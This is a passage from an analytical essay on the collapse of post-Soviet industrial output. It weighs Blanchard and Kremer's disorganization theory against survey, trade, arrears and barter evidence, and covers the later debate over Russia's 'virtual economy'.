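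Firms also cooperate more when they expect to deal with each other again. In the third model, a supplier that could never come back would be less willing to leave for an offer that might not last. But it has this reason to stay only if its customer is likely to survive, and in the early 1990s people expected many state firms to close or change suppliers. Blanchard and Kremer compare this with the nineteenth-century whaling industry, where long-standing cooperation began to break down as the industry collapsed. They also point to evidence that Soviet enterprises took the plan less seriously in the mid-1980s as reform became more likely.

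Ickes thinks this gets the behaviour of Russian firms wrong. In his account, they clung to their old partners and searched very little for new ones. A firm that joined a new chain risked hold-up by people it had no history with, and new customers typically had to pay in advance, while old ones could buy on credit. He concludes that specificity and uncertainty kept firms where they were and slowed change.

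Hendley, Murrell and Ryterman, in *A Regional Analysis of Transactional Strategies of Russian Enterprises*, support him on the firms' preferences. The 328 industrial enterprises in their 1997 survey strongly preferred to work with long-term partners. In all six regions, well over half had used meetings between lower-level managers to resolve problems with suppliers, and those that did rated the meetings above 7 out of 10 for effectiveness. However, the survey could only reach enterprises that were still operating, so it missed those that had closed because their suppliers stopped delivering. Firms may well have tried to keep their old partners and still lost many of them.

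In the third model, a firm with cash can keep its key workers by guaranteeing each of them a wage of 1, whatever the others do. Workers with lower outside offers then have no reason to leave, so if no offer is above 1, everyone stays and the guarantee costs the firm nothing extra. But the workers have to believe that the firm could pay even if things went wrong, and a state firm close to bankruptcy could not convince them. Foreign owners usually could, which is one reason Blanchard and Kremer thought foreign investment would help.

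Marin and Schnitzer (2000), in *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, argue that a shortage of cash can sometimes help production. They assume that inputs are scarce, so the buyer has to spend money finding a supplier first. In the chain above, suppose the steel mill has to spend 4 to find a mine. If it has cash to pay for the ore, it keeps only half of its 6.25, which doesn't cover the search, so it never starts looking. If it has no cash, the mine has to deliver on credit. If collecting the debt would cost the mine 5, the mill can withhold 5, which covers its search and leaves the mine 1.25, so production goes ahead.

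This works only within narrow limits. If collecting the debt cost 7, the mine would refuse to deliver, and if it cost 3, the mill would still not recover its 4. Marin and Schnitzer accept that severe credit problems stop production, and see barter as a way for buyers without cash to make their promises believable. Their model doesn't overturn Blanchard and Kremer's point about cash, which concerns the separate problem of getting many people to stay at once.

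The last protection is vertical integration, in which one company owns several steps of production and does not need to bargain over the goods that pass between them. Ickes notes that a Soviet ministry had run each chain much like a single company with many plants, so merging the firms would have restored what the reforms took apart. Soviet enterprises already had some in-house production, set up to guard against late deliveries, but it was little help in replacing lost suppliers. One industrial firm, for instance, had built pigpens to feed its workers. After 1991 food was available in the markets, but the firm might need an engine part whose only supplier no longer took orders from Moscow.

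Buying up the rest of the chain runs into the same bargaining problem. Once most of the firms have merged, the last one can demand a very high price, because the others are worth little without it. Each owner would therefore rather sell last. Many suppliers also served more than one industry, so it was unclear which customer should own them. A firm could start making the missing part itself, but that took time.

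### The problem of unsold goods

Ickes finds nothing unusual in the models' assumption that each input is essential, and he accepts that firms could rarely enforce contracts early in the transition. His main objection is that all three models are about supply. He argues that if missing inputs were holding back production, factories should have had no trouble selling what they did make. Yet unsold goods piled up as output fell, and many enterprises kept shipping products that nobody paid for. He thinks it more likely that freeing prices had made many Soviet goods too expensive for anyone to buy.

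Broken supply links can leave goods unsold. When a tractor works stops for lack of engines, its tyre supplier is left with tyres it can't sell, and a survey would record weak demand at the tyre plant. This can explain unsold parts and materials but not unsold finished goods, so at least that part of the decline needs another explanation.

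## Did goods with more complicated supply chains fall further?

The maker of a product that needs many different inputs relies on more deals that can fail. If broken supply links caused much of the collapse, output of these complex products should have fallen furthest. There is no obvious reason why weak demand would hurt a product more because it takes many inputs to make. Blanchard and Kremer tested this prediction and found that output of complex goods did fall further. The extra fall was modest compared with the overall drop in output, and its size depends on which other differences between goods they allowed for.

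Blanchard and Kremer had International Monetary Fund data on the output of 159 goods in nine countries: Russia, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Albania and Macedonia. Albania and Macedonia were never part of the Soviet Union, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan are missing. They chose these countries partly because figures existed and partly because they already thought disorganization might have been important there, so the result may not hold for the whole region. Complete figures would have given 1,431 pairs of a country and a good, but the test uses only 308.

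For each pair, they calculated the change in output from 1992 to 1994, or from 1991 to 1994 for Russia. A note beneath their results gives 1990 to 1992 for the other countries, which conflicts with the text. Output fell by 46 percent on average. Outside Russia, the 1992 starting date leaves out any changes in 1990 and 1991, when supply links were already breaking.

### How the complexity index works

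The measure of complexity comes from a 1990 input-output table for Russia, which shows what each of about 100 sectors bought from the others. To score a sector, Blanchard and Kremer took the share of each input in the sector's total, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the sum from one:

complexity = 1 − (sum of squared input shares)

A good with a single input scores 0. A good made from two inputs in equal amounts scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. With ten equal inputs, each share is 0.1 and the score is 1 − (10 × 0.1²) = 0.9.

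The score depends on how evenly the inputs are balanced as well as how many there are. If one of the ten inputs makes up 82 percent of the total and the other nine make up 2 percent each, the score is 0.32, lower than for two equal inputs. Oil refineries score 0.24, about what the formula gives when one input, presumably crude oil, makes up 87 percent of the total. Tractors and farm machinery score 0.87, bread 0.34, and cotton products 0.19, the lowest of all.

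The index fits the theory only roughly. In the models, every essential input matters equally, but the index gives hardly any weight to a cheap one such as a fuel pump. It also treats specialised parts and common materials alike. Blanchard and Kremer point out that several specialised parts from the same sector count as one input, while ordinary goods from many sectors make a product look complex even if the buyer has many possible suppliers. As a result, logging scores higher than railway equipment (0.88 against 0.84), and peat scores the same as tractors.

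They sensibly left these odd scores alone, since correcting them by hand would have let their expectations influence the data. Errors also arise because each good gets the score of its whole sector, and Russian scores are used for all nine countries. Random errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect of complexity could be larger than estimated.

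### How much further complex goods fell

The test is a regression, which estimates how output varied with complexity while holding certain other factors fixed. It gives each country its own baseline, so in effect it compares tractors with bread inside Russia rather than Russian tractors with Georgian ones.

When complexity is the only other factor in the regression, its coefficient is −37.7, so a good with a score of 1 would have fallen 37.7 percentage points further than a good with a score of 0. No two sectors are that far apart, so a difference of one standard deviation, which measures how far goods typically are from the average, is more useful. For complexity it is 0.16, which corresponds to a further fall of about 6 percentage points (37.7 × 0.16). If an average good fell by 46 percent, a good one standard deviation more complex would have fallen by about 52 percent. The expected gap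 between tractors and bread is 20 points.

Part of this gap may come from falling demand. In any recession, people put off buying durable goods such as cars and refrigerators, and these goods also tend to be complex. Blanchard and Kremer therefore added a variable for whether a good is durable. They also used two measures of how much a sector had depended on subsidies, taken from work on Russia by Esther Duflo and Claudia Senik-Leygonie. The price ratio compares world prices with domestic prices in 1990. Cost growth is how fast the prices of a sector's inputs rose from 1990 to 1992, as cheap supplies ended. The table gives the main results.

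| Other factors held fixed, besides country | Complexity coefficient | Standard error | Extra fall for one standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −37.7 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Durability | −22.4 | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Cost growth | −56.1 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Durability and cost growth | −43.2 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Durability, cost growth and price ratio | −41.7 | 12.1 | 6.7 |

Controlling for durability alone cuts the effect to less than 4 points and makes it uncertain. The coefficient is −22.4, and its standard error, which measures how far the estimate might be off by chance, is 11.9. Its size falls just short of the usual threshold for trusting a coefficient, about twice the standard error, although Blanchard and Kremer call it significant. They also warn that classifying goods only as durable or not is crude. A car lasts longer than a coat, for example, and some of that difference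 could still affect the complexity coefficient.

Adding cost growth makes the effect larger again. Costs had risen fastest for some of the simpler goods, which reduced their output and hid part of the difference between simple and complex goods. Blanchard and Kremer summarise the effect as roughly 3 percent when they include durability and 5 to 8 percent when they don't. This understates their results, because the effect is nearly 7 points when they include both durability and cost growth.

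The loss of cheap inputs, however, seems to have mattered at least as much as complexity. In the third row of the table, a one-standard-deviation increase in cost growth is associated with an extra fall of about 10 points, slightly more than for complexity.

The standard errors are probably too small as well. They are calculated as if the 308 observations were independent, but all goods from the same sector share one complexity score, and the same score appears in each country. If Russian steelmaking declined for a reason unrelated to complexity, output of several steel products would have fallen together, and each would count as separate evidence in the test.

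None of these figures measures how much of the average fall of 46 percent came from broken supply links. If broken links had cut the output of every good by 40 percent, whether simple or complex, the country baselines would absorb the whole loss and the complexity coefficient would be zero. The coefficient could also overstate the effect of broken links. If customers switched to imported machines as soon as they could buy them, output of complex goods would have fallen further even without supply problems.

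A factory with one supplier can lose that supplier, so nothing in the models supports assuming that a good with a complexity score of zero lost nothing through broken links. Under that assumption, the average score of 0.72 would give an estimate of the overall effect: disorganization would account for 27 of the 46 points using the first coefficient in the table, and 16 using the second.

### What firms gave as the reason

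Surveys that asked firms what limited their production give more direct evidence. The Russian Economic Barometer regularly surveyed about 500 industrial firms, of which 30 to 40 percent replied. Firms could name more than one problem. The table shows the percentage that named each.

| Year | Shortage of materials | Insufficient demand | Lack of money | Shortage of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82 | 4 | 18 | 28 |
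| 1992 | 46 | 51 | 45 | 8 |
| 1993 | 23 | 41 | 62 | 6 |
| 1994 | 19 | 48 | 64 | 5 |
| 1995 | 22 | 47 | 64 | 8 |

The 1991 figure of 82 percent is weak evidence of disorganization, because most prices were still fixed, and fixed prices cause shortages even when supply links are working. Blanchard and Kremer looked for earlier surveys to compare it with and found none, so these data don't show whether the figure was unusual by Soviet standards.

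The 46 percent in 1992 is better evidence because Russia had freed most prices that January, so a buyer who could offer more money should normally have been able to get steel. But Blanchard and Kremer admit that they don't know exactly what firms meant by a shortage. Some may have been complaining about sharp price increases. Local authorities may also have kept some prices low and rationed the goods, a possibility that Blanchard and Kremer mention but did not test.

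From 1993 onwards, about a fifth of firms reported shortages. That was still high for a market economy, but two to three times as many firms cited lack of money or demand. These categories overlap, because the director of a factory that can't pay for steel could reasonably report either a shortage of steel or a lack of money. The survey therefore probably understates supply trouble, though it is hard to say by how much.

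According to Russian statistics on working time, complete stoppages took up 10 percent of working hours in August 1992, 10 percent in 1993, 18 percent in 1994 and 7 percent in the first half of 1995. Lack of materials caused between 35 and 53 percent of the lost time, or about 4 to 6 percent of all working hours. Lack of demand caused more in every year except 1995.

Stoppages on that scale can't directly account for a large part of the collapse. But the figures include only the hours when production stopped entirely, so a tractor factory that ran one of its three assembly lines, or had already dismissed half its workers, would show no lost time.

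### Poland and Kyrgyzstan

Shortages eased much faster in Poland. In October 1989, 62 percent of Polish firms said that shortages of supplies or labour were limiting production. The share fell to 37 percent in January 1990, when Poland began its rapid reforms, and to 10 percent by April. The Russian figures are for whole years, so they could hide a similar drop during 1992, but Russian firms still reported more shortages in 1993 than Polish firms did three months into their reforms.

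Later surveys show the same divide. Between 1992 and early 1996, the share of firms reporting shortages of materials stayed between 3 and 11 percent in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, similar to Western Europe. It ranged from 21 to 32 percent in Latvia and from 13 to 43 percent in Lithuania. Romania and Bulgaria also had high figures, though neither had been a Soviet republic. Blanchard and Kremer acknowledge that the shortages could be a result of the fall in output rather than its cause, because when firms close for any reason, their customers lose a supplier.

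Poland's GDP fell by almost a fifth, although shortages were rare after the first few months. Output could therefore fall steeply when a country left central planning, even without much disorganization. Some of the fall in Russia may have had the same causes as the fall in Poland, so disorganization may not explain all of it.

Shortages were worse in Kyrgyzstan than in Russia. In a 1993 survey for the International Labour Organization, 63 percent of wood and paper firms and 57 percent of food processors called shortages of materials their main problem, while 16 and 13 percent, respectively, named low demand. More firms named shortages than low demand in every industry group except non-metallic minerals, which includes cement and glass. However, prices in Kyrgyzstan were rising by 23 percent a month that year, equivalent to a twelvefold increase over a year, and inflation that high disrupts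 trade in any economy.

From these surveys, Blanchard and Kremer conclude that disorganization mattered little in Central Europe, somewhat in Russia and the Baltic states, and a great deal in the other successor states. The evidence is reasonable for the first two groups but weak for the third, where it comes mainly from a survey of one of the eleven countries, Kyrgyzstan.

The Kyrgyz answers also don't fit well with the complexity test. Food processing was among the industries with the most shortages, yet most of its branches have low complexity scores, such as 0.34 for bread, 0.57 for dairy products and 0.58 for meat. Non-metallic minerals had the fewest shortages, at 26 percent, but cement and glass have some of the highest scores, at 0.90 and 0.93. Six industry groups in one small country are too little evidence to overturn a regression with 308 observations, but they suggest that the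 index may not be a good guide to where supply failed. A bakery without flour, for example, might be worse off than a glassworks that has to find a new supplier for one of its many inputs.

### Were the missing inputs foreign or domestic?

In the Kyrgyz survey, industries that bought a larger share of their materials from outside the country did not report more shortages after the Soviet Union broke up. Blanchard and Kremer were surprised to find that the correlation was about zero. They take this as a sign that the shortages came mainly from disorganization inside Kyrgyzstan, not from the collapse of trade with the other former republics.

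This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The comparison covers only a few industries, and it counts only inputs that factories bought directly from abroad. If a Kyrgyz furniture maker bought its glue from a local plant that depended on Russian chemicals, the survey would record the glue as domestic, and a break in the supply of those chemicals would look like a domestic shortage.

*Extending the economics of disorganization* (Bevan, Estrin and colleagues, 2001) repeated the complexity test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan, the two large countries missing from the original sample. It first found the same result, that output fell further where domestic supply chains were longer and more complex. After adding separate measures of complexity for trade within the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association that most of the successor states joined, and for trade with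 all other countries, it found that complexity in trade outside the CIS was the significant factor.

*Extending the economics of disorganization* attributes this to the end of Comecon and the switch to payment in hard currency, and treats both as at least as important as the breakdown of domestic links. A Ukrainian factory that needed a Czechoslovak pump, for instance, now had to obtain dollars to buy it. This problem differs from the ones in Blanchard and Kremer's models because the two firms might agree on a price at once and still be unable to trade.

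The result also casts some doubt on the original regression, which measured complexity with a Russian table and had no separate variable for foreign trade. Products with many domestic inputs may well have had many imported ones too. If so, some of the effect attributed to complicated domestic supply chains could reflect the loss of imports.

The Kyrgyz survey and the later study seem to conflict on the importance of foreign links, but they measured different things. The survey recorded the shortages that factories reported and grouped all foreign materials together, while the study measured output and separated the CIS from the rest of the world. A factory that had lost its Comecon partners could have reported low demand or lack of money in the survey instead of a shortage.

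Neither piece of evidence shows a separate effect from the collapse of trade between the former republics, which is odd, since most accounts give that collapse a large role in the industrial decline. One possible reason is that the loss of trade hit nearly every industry, and comparisons between industries can't detect damage that all of them shared.

### Evidence from individual firms

State firms inherited their trading partners from the planners, while new private firms chose their own, so disorganization should mainly have hurt the state firms. In *Disorganization in the process of transition*, a study of 300 Ukrainian firms, Konings and Walsh (1999) found that disorganization slowed the growth of employment and productivity in state firms but not in new private ones. State firms with more outdated machinery were hurt more.

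This is probably the best support for the theory after the complexity test, because a general slump would not obviously spare new firms. It is not conclusive, because new firms may have gone into simpler businesses, where a missing supplier was easy to replace. That would have protected them regardless of who chose their partners.

In a companion paper, *Employment dynamics of newly established and traditional firms* (1999), the same two economists added 150 Russian firms. They found that disorganization limited employment in Ukraine but not in Russia, and attributed the difference to the nature and timing of restructuring. This agrees with the surveys, in which shortages had become a secondary complaint in Russia by 1993. The smaller Russian sample may also partly explain the difference, since it makes a modest effect harder to detect.

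In the World Bank paper *Disorganization or self-organization*, Recanatini and Ryterman accept that the loss of Soviet coordination reduced output early in the transition, but add that businesses responded by forming associations, which the original theory leaves out. If these groups helped members find and trust new partners, the damage should have faded sooner than the models imply.

More recent research has better data but tests slightly different claims. Natkhov and Pyle (2023), in *Revealed in Transition*, compared Russian districts within the same province, so differences in provincial policy can't explain their results. After Russia freed its markets in 1992, districts whose inherited industries were more vulnerable to reform lost more of their night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity that doesn't depend on what firms report. Support for the pro-market president also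 fell further there. Natkhov and Pyle describe the industries that planners left behind as poorly prepared for competition, which could equally describe factories with fragile supply links or factories whose products nobody wanted.

Blanchard and Kremer did not observe which firms traded with each other, so they inferred these links from sector averages. Ukrainian railway records from the 2014 conflict do show trade between individual firms, though for a much later and more local shock. Korovkin and colleagues found that output fell substantially both at firms with suppliers in the conflict areas and at firms with customers there. Firms also moved business away from partners that were only indirectly exposed, such as a supplier whose own supplier was in a conflict area.

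## What happened to trade and payment between factories?

Trade between the successor states fell by at least 65 percent from 1990 to the end of 1993, according to World Bank figures in The Moscow Times' *Report Intervention Slowing Recovery*. Exports to the rest of the world, including the former Comecon countries, fell by 46 percent, to $58 billion, and imports fell by 63 percent, to $45 billion.

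A factory that produces less also buys and sells less, so these figures don't show how much of the damage began with trade. In *Trade in the new independent states*, the World Bank volume the figures come from, Michalopoulos and Tarr describe the declines in output and trade as linked and say that the republics' dependence on one another made both worse.

Comecon members settled their accounts in transferable roubles, a bookkeeping unit that a country could not spend outside the bloc. That system ended on 1 January 1991 (Dabrowski, 2016). Soviet buyers then needed dollars, which soon became harder to get because the Soviet foreign trade bank, Vneshekonombank, collapsed. The Moscow Times' *Trade Grows in Vnesh Bonds* reports that its failure set off a huge chain of missed payments by Russian trading companies to foreign suppliers.

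### Measuring the fall in trade

These percentages are inexact because they depend on exchange rates as well as on the quantity of goods traded. Suppose Ukraine sent Russia 1,000 engines in 1990 and another 1,000 in 1993. At the official exchange rate, the first delivery might count as $10 million. If the rouble then lost value against the dollar faster than engine prices rose, the second might count as only $4 million. Recorded trade would fall by 60 percent even though the number of engines stayed the same.

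Djankov and Freund (2000), in *Disintegration*, point to two more problems. Planned prices were not market prices, and firms probably reported barter deals at low values to avoid taxes and tariffs. They partly avoided these problems by studying who traded with whom instead of how much, using data on nine Russian regions and the 14 other republics for 1987–90 and 1994–96.

Before the breakup, the Russian regions did about 65 percent of their trade within the Soviet Union with one another. By the mid-1990s, that share had risen to about 80 percent. If trade inside Russia had held steady, this shift would mean that trade with the other republics fell by 54 percent. Trade inside Russia almost certainly shrank too, which implies a larger fall, so the World Bank's estimate of 65 percent is plausible.

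Djankov and Freund also used a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Under central planning, Russian regions traded no more with each other than with republics that were equally distant and had economies of the same size, but in 1994–96 they traded about 60 percent more with each other. Doubling the distance between two places was associated with about 25 percent less trade under central planning, when the state subsidised long hauls, and about 55 percent less afterwards.

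The 60 percent figure depends on the method. Losing trade also lowers a region's income, so Djankov and Freund ran a second version that used population to correct for this. In that version, trade between Russian regions was below the expected level before the breakup and close to it afterwards. Both versions show a shift towards trade within Russia.

Tariffs seem to explain most of the shift. Once Djankov and Freund controlled for tariffs, the preference for domestic partners was too small to distinguish from zero. Trade with countries that had signed a free trade agreement with Russia still looked much like trade inside Russia. But a country with high tariffs might also have had a worse payment system or have deliberately turned to Western customers, and the tariff variable could reflect those differences. The regressions also leave out 1991–93, when the payment system was at its worst.

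Pairs of places that had traded heavily under central planning still did so in the mid-1990s, after allowing for size and distance. An earlier version of the study, published by Djankov and Freund in 1998, attributed much of this to existing infrastructure. A railway built to carry Ukrainian coal to Russia doesn't help sell that coal to Germany. The new border was also a fairly weak barrier by international standards. Research that Djankov and Freund cite found that Canadian provinces traded about twelve times as much with each other as with American states in 1996, after allowing for size and distance.

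Some of the lost trade would probably not have survived in any market economy. Fidrmuc and Fidrmuc (2000), in *Disintegration and Trade*, estimate that around the time of the breakup the Soviet republics traded about 43 times as much with each other as the gravity equation predicts. This suggests that trade between the republics would have fallen a long way even with open borders and working banks. The estimate doesn't prove that the trade was wasteful, because parts of one country always trade heavily with each other, as the Canadian example shows.

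### How a delivery between Ukraine and Russia failed

The successor states had neither. Take an engine plant in Ukraine that buys steel from a mill in Russia and sells its engines to a Russian tractor works. Until 1991, one plan covered both deliveries, and one state bank, Gosbank, moved the money from one account to another. In 1992–93 the trade could fail at any of these points:

1. The engine plant orders steel and tells its bank to pay. Each country now has its own central bank, so the payment has to go from the plant's bank to the National Bank of Ukraine, then to the Central Bank of Russia and on to the mill's bank. This can take weeks or even months.
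2. Ukraine buys more from Russia than it sells there, and its central bank can lend roubles to Ukrainian firms, which spend some of them on Russian goods. From July 1992, the Russian central bank processes payments only up to a credit limit for each country. When Ukraine reaches its limit, the plant's payment waits, even if the plant has plenty of money in its account.
3. If the steel does arrive, the plant builds the engines but may need an export licence. Governments are short of goods and want to keep them at home.
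4. The engines then have to pass new customs posts on what used to be an internal boundary.
5. The tractor works pays by the same slow route. Leijonhufvud put inflation in the year to late 1992 at 1,200 percent or more. At that rate, a payment that takes three months loses almost half its value on the way.
6. In November 1992, Ukraine stops using the rouble altogether. The two firms now also need an exchange rate and a bank willing to convert one weak currency into another.

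As with the loss of Comecon trade, firms could agree on every price and still be unable to trade. Slow payment could also make the bargaining fail, because a supplier who expects to wait three months for devalued money has good reason to accept a worse offer from a buyer who pays in dollars.

Economists disagreed about the rouble zone, in which the successor states shared a currency in 1992–93. According to *The Disintegration of the Soviet Union*, a paper from the Brussels research institute CEPS, some argued that the zone was inflationary and should have ended sooner, and that much of the trade it supported had never made commercial sense. Others argued that economies so closely tied together should have stayed in an economic and monetary union.

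Czechoslovakia's split in 1993 suggests that the way countries separated affected their trade. Dabrowski counts it as the only one of the new currency separations that was orderly and caused no major disruption to trade. However, Fidrmuc and Fidrmuc studied this split alongside the Soviet and Yugoslav breakups and found that trade weakened sharply afterward. An orderly exit from the rouble might therefore have saved some deliveries in 1992 and 1993 without preserving the old volume of trade for long.

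Rising energy prices added to the unpaid balances. As Russia raised the low prices it had charged the other republics for oil and gas, those republics had to send more goods for the same fuel. If a tonne of oil had once traded for one engine and now traded for three, Ukraine would have had to deliver three times as many engines for the same amount of oil, at a time when it was making fewer. When it could not deliver enough, it went into debt, which held up payments for other goods. Even a perfect payment system would not have prevented this loss, because it came from the change in prices.

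### Rebuilding a network in Estonia

Estonia was the first country to leave the rouble zone. In *The collapse and reemergence of networks within and between Republics*, Davis, Patterson and Grazin (1996) compared the suppliers and customers of successful and unsuccessful Estonian firms before and after independence. The successful firms had dealt mainly with partners inside Estonia in Soviet times, while the unsuccessful ones had depended on partners elsewhere in the Soviet Union and had to find new ones.

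After independence, the difference between the two groups' networks disappeared, because both had lost their links to the former Soviet Union. The firms that had to rebuild still did worse, perhaps because they had lost time and money searching for new partners, or because those partners were less suitable. Another possible explanation is that businesses that sold locally, such as bakeries, had an easier time in the 1990s than electronics plants did, whatever happened to their suppliers.

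### How one unpaid bill became three

Even a delivery within one country could go unpaid. Suppose a steel mill sells steel on credit to an engine plant for 60, the engine plant sells engines to a tractor works for 100, and the tractor works sells tractors to farms for 150:

1. The farms have no money, so 150 goes unpaid.
2. The tractor works was counting on that money and can't pay the engine plant its 100.
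3. The engine plant can't pay the steel mill its 60.

Overdue debts, or arrears, now total 310, although they all began with the 150 the farms owe. If the farms paid, everybody else could pay too. Total arrears are therefore larger than the amount of money missing, and the gap grows with the length of the chain. Still, the steel mill is short of money and can't pay its workers, even though it has never dealt with a farm.

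Many Soviet steel mills kept delivering to customers that didn't pay, at least at first, whereas a Western mill would probably have stopped. In Leijonhufvud's account, whole industries kept up their old deliveries with the help of their former ministries, at arbitrary prices and without settling their accounts. The firms asked the government for subsidies and let debts pile up when it refused. Most had never needed working capital, the money a firm needs between paying for inputs and selling its product, and they had no bank or stock market to raise it from.

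Leijonhufvud thought the government could not credibly threaten these firms with bankruptcy, because one failure could bring down a firm's suppliers and customers. He also thought sparing them could make economic sense, because prices were so arbitrary that a plant that looked hopeless on paper might be worth keeping, and closing it could cost more than its losses.

Russian firms' overdue debts to each other and to the tax office reached almost 10 percent of GDP in the crisis of 1992–93, according to Marin and Schnitzer. By 1997, overdue debts between firms alone had passed 20 percent.

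### How common was barter?

The tractor works in the example above has tractors but no money. It can give some tractors to the engine plant, which can pass them on to the steel mill. In Russia, this kind of barter grew from about 5 percent of firms' sales in 1993 to around 60 percent in 1998, according to the figures Marin and Schnitzer use.

Those figures are not comparable, or at least the second is too high for the economy as a whole, because the survey behind it covered only firms that bartered (Marin, Kaufmann and Gorochowskij, *Barter in Transition Economies*, 2000). A preliminary World Bank and EBRD survey that also included firms that did not barter gave much lower shares.

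| Country | Barter share in 1996 (%) | Barter share in 1999 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 21.7 | 32.8 |
| Moldova | 29.6 | 26.3 |
| Russia | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| Ukraine | 20.3 | 24.0 |
| Slovakia | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Uzbekistan | 23.2 | 10.2 |
| Georgia | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Poland | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Armenia | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Hungary | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The extent of barter did not depend only on how far output fell. Firms in Armenia and Georgia hardly bartered, although both countries lost more than half their GDP, while barter was common in Croatia and Slovakia, which were never part of the Soviet Union.

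In 1997, Marin and her colleagues asked 55 firms in three Ukrainian cities about 165 barter deals, three per firm. In 87.5 percent of the deals, the firm called the lack of cash a very important reason for bartering. Faster payment was very important in 72 percent and the chance to use up stock in 66 percent. Taxes were rated very important in only 9.5 percent of answers, though that figure may be too low. When a firm owed taxes, its bank passed incoming money on to the state, so the firm had a strong reason to prefer payment in goods and may have been reluctant to admit this to an interviewer.

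### Goods as a hostage

A shortage of cash explains why a buyer would offer goods, but not why a supplier would trust the buyer to deliver them when the buyer's promise of money was worthless. Marin and Schnitzer argue that the goods serve as a hostage, something the buyer stands to lose by cheating.

Their model treats barter as two linked sales. Recall the steel mill without cash that spends 4 to find a mine and can earn 6.25 from the ore. The mine refuses to deliver if collecting the debt would cost it 7. Now suppose the mill can also make rails:

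1. The rails cost 2 to make and are worth 10 to a buyer. In an ordinary sale, the mill and the buyer would split the gain at a price of 6, and the mill would earn 4.
2. The mill promises the rails to the mine at a price of only 4, which leaves the mill a profit of 2.
3. Once it has the ore, the mill could break its promise and sell the rails to somebody else for 6. But the mine has a contract for these particular rails and an even chance of blocking the sale. Cheating is then worth 2 on average (half of 4), no more than the mill earns by keeping its word.
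4. The mill delivers. It never pays for the ore, but the mine has saved 2 on the rails. The mill earns 6.25 from the ore, minus 4 for the search and 2 for the discount, so it comes out 0.25 ahead.

This arrangement works because a claim on goods is easier to enforce than a claim on money. Roubles are interchangeable, so the mine can't tell whether the mill has spent the ones meant for it, but rails are easier to trace. Goods work best as collateral when they are valuable but hard to sell secretly to anyone else. The mine also doesn't have to queue with the mill's other creditors, as it would in a bankruptcy.

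Marin and Schnitzer expect a little barter to help production and a lot to hurt it, because when barter makes debts too easy to collect, buyers without cash lose their bargaining power. The averages from the Ukrainian survey fit this prediction. Firms that bartered between 20 and 60 percent of their output grew 1.4 percentage points faster than the national economy from 1994 to 1996. Firms that bartered less than 20 percent grew 0.3 points more slowly, and those that bartered more than 60 percent grew about 1.3 points more slowly.

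Those averages may reflect a few fast-growing firms, since growth varied enormously within the middle group. The regressions also do not confirm the pattern. For the whole sample, the coefficient on barter is negative and the coefficient on its square is positive, which implies a U shape rather than a hump. Marin and Schnitzer find a positive effect among firms that bartered little, but it is not statistically significant. The effect of complexity also nearly disappears when they add bank debt to the regression, which suggests tight credit as an alternative cause of the fall in output.

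The prices in the barter deals are better evidence. Suppliers charged on average 3.4 percent more than in cash deals, and took goods in return at 1.2 percent below their cash price. Buyers with larger arrears gave bigger discounts on their goods, as the hostage argument would suggest.

Other answers in the same survey fit the hostage argument less well. In 46 percent of the deals, both sides delivered in the same month, and in another 14 percent the buyer's goods came first. Only 37 percent involved credit that a hostage could secure. The firms had agreed on the credit beforehand in fewer than half of those, and often the supplier waited only because the buyer could not or would not pay. The lack of courts was rated a very important reason for barter in just 6 percent of answers. The hostage argument probably explains a minority of the deals. In the rest, firms without cash seem to have paid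 with whatever they had.

### Barter as a way to hide losses

Clifford Gaddy of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Barry Ickes had a much less favourable view. They called the Russian system a "virtual economy". In *Current Research on Russia*, Ickes traces the term to a report for the Russian government on the country's 210 largest enterprises. Brookings' *Russia's Virtual Economy* defines the virtual economy as the informal arrangements that let firms keep making goods worth less than their inputs.

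Suppose a gas company supplies a tractor works with gas worth 100, and the tractors offered in return would sell for only 70 in cash. The loss of 30 would be obvious if the firms used money, but barter lets them value the tractors at 100 and treat the bill as settled. The gas company then gives the tractors to the government in place of 100 in taxes. Nobody's books show a loss, but the government has received tractors worth only 70.

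Governments accepted such payments. Brookings' *Beyond a Bailout* reports that firms paid 40 percent of Russian federal taxes in 1997 in something other than money, and that industrial companies ended that year with more workers than they had at the start. In 1998 the Jamestown Foundation described a deal to pay for gas with food as typical, because the food was valued at inflated prices and the state would eventually bear the cost.

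Gaddy and Ickes add in Brookings' *The Virtual Economy Revisited* that factories had a claim on these transfers because of their "relational capital", meaning goodwill with officials and other managers. A director with money to spare could modernise his plant or build goodwill with the governor, and the goodwill often brought a better return. Ericson and Ickes (2000) show in *A model of Russia's "virtual economy"* that such transfers can suit everyone involved and still hinder restructuring.

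Marin and her colleagues tested this view against their data on Ukrainian barter deals and rejected it. If barter had been a subsidy from energy producers to factories, those producers would have got poor prices. Instead, electricity and gas firms gained about 4 percent compared with cash deals, whether selling or buying, while machinery makers gained 3 percent as sellers and lost 9 percent as buyers. Private firms bartered as much as state firms, and inefficient firms no more than efficient ones.

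These tests have several weaknesses. The price differences between sectors are not statistically significant, and the figures for energy come from fewer than 20 deals on each side. The survey compared barter prices with cash prices, but a factory that hardly ever sold for cash might have quoted a cash price that no buyer would have paid. The survey also measured efficiency as the dollar value of output per worker. If barter inflated the value of output, as Gaddy and Ickes claim, an inefficient factory would look efficient. The virtual economy theory was also about Russia, which had gas to give away, whereas Ukraine had to import much of its gas.

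The argument went on for some years. Marin replied to Ickes in *The Vanishing Barter Economy in Russia*, arguing that the Russian data also favour her explanation, lack of trust.

The two accounts are more compatible than their proponents allow. A tractor factory that paid its suppliers in tractors could keep running, which was useful if the tractors were worth making and harmful if they weren't. A survey of barter deals can't settle whether they were, because it gives little evidence of what the goods would have fetched from a customer free to refuse them. Marin and her colleagues themselves worried about the longer term. Firms that financed each other through barter gave banks little reason to enter the market, and the more firms bartered, the harder it became to find anyone who would pay in money.

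### Business associations in place of planners

Barter gave factories a way to pay, but they still had to find trading partners. In 1997, the Ukrainian firms had no alternative partner for 20 percent of the surveyed sales and only a few for another 37 percent. Gossnab, the state supply agency, had stopped choosing their partners more than five years earlier.

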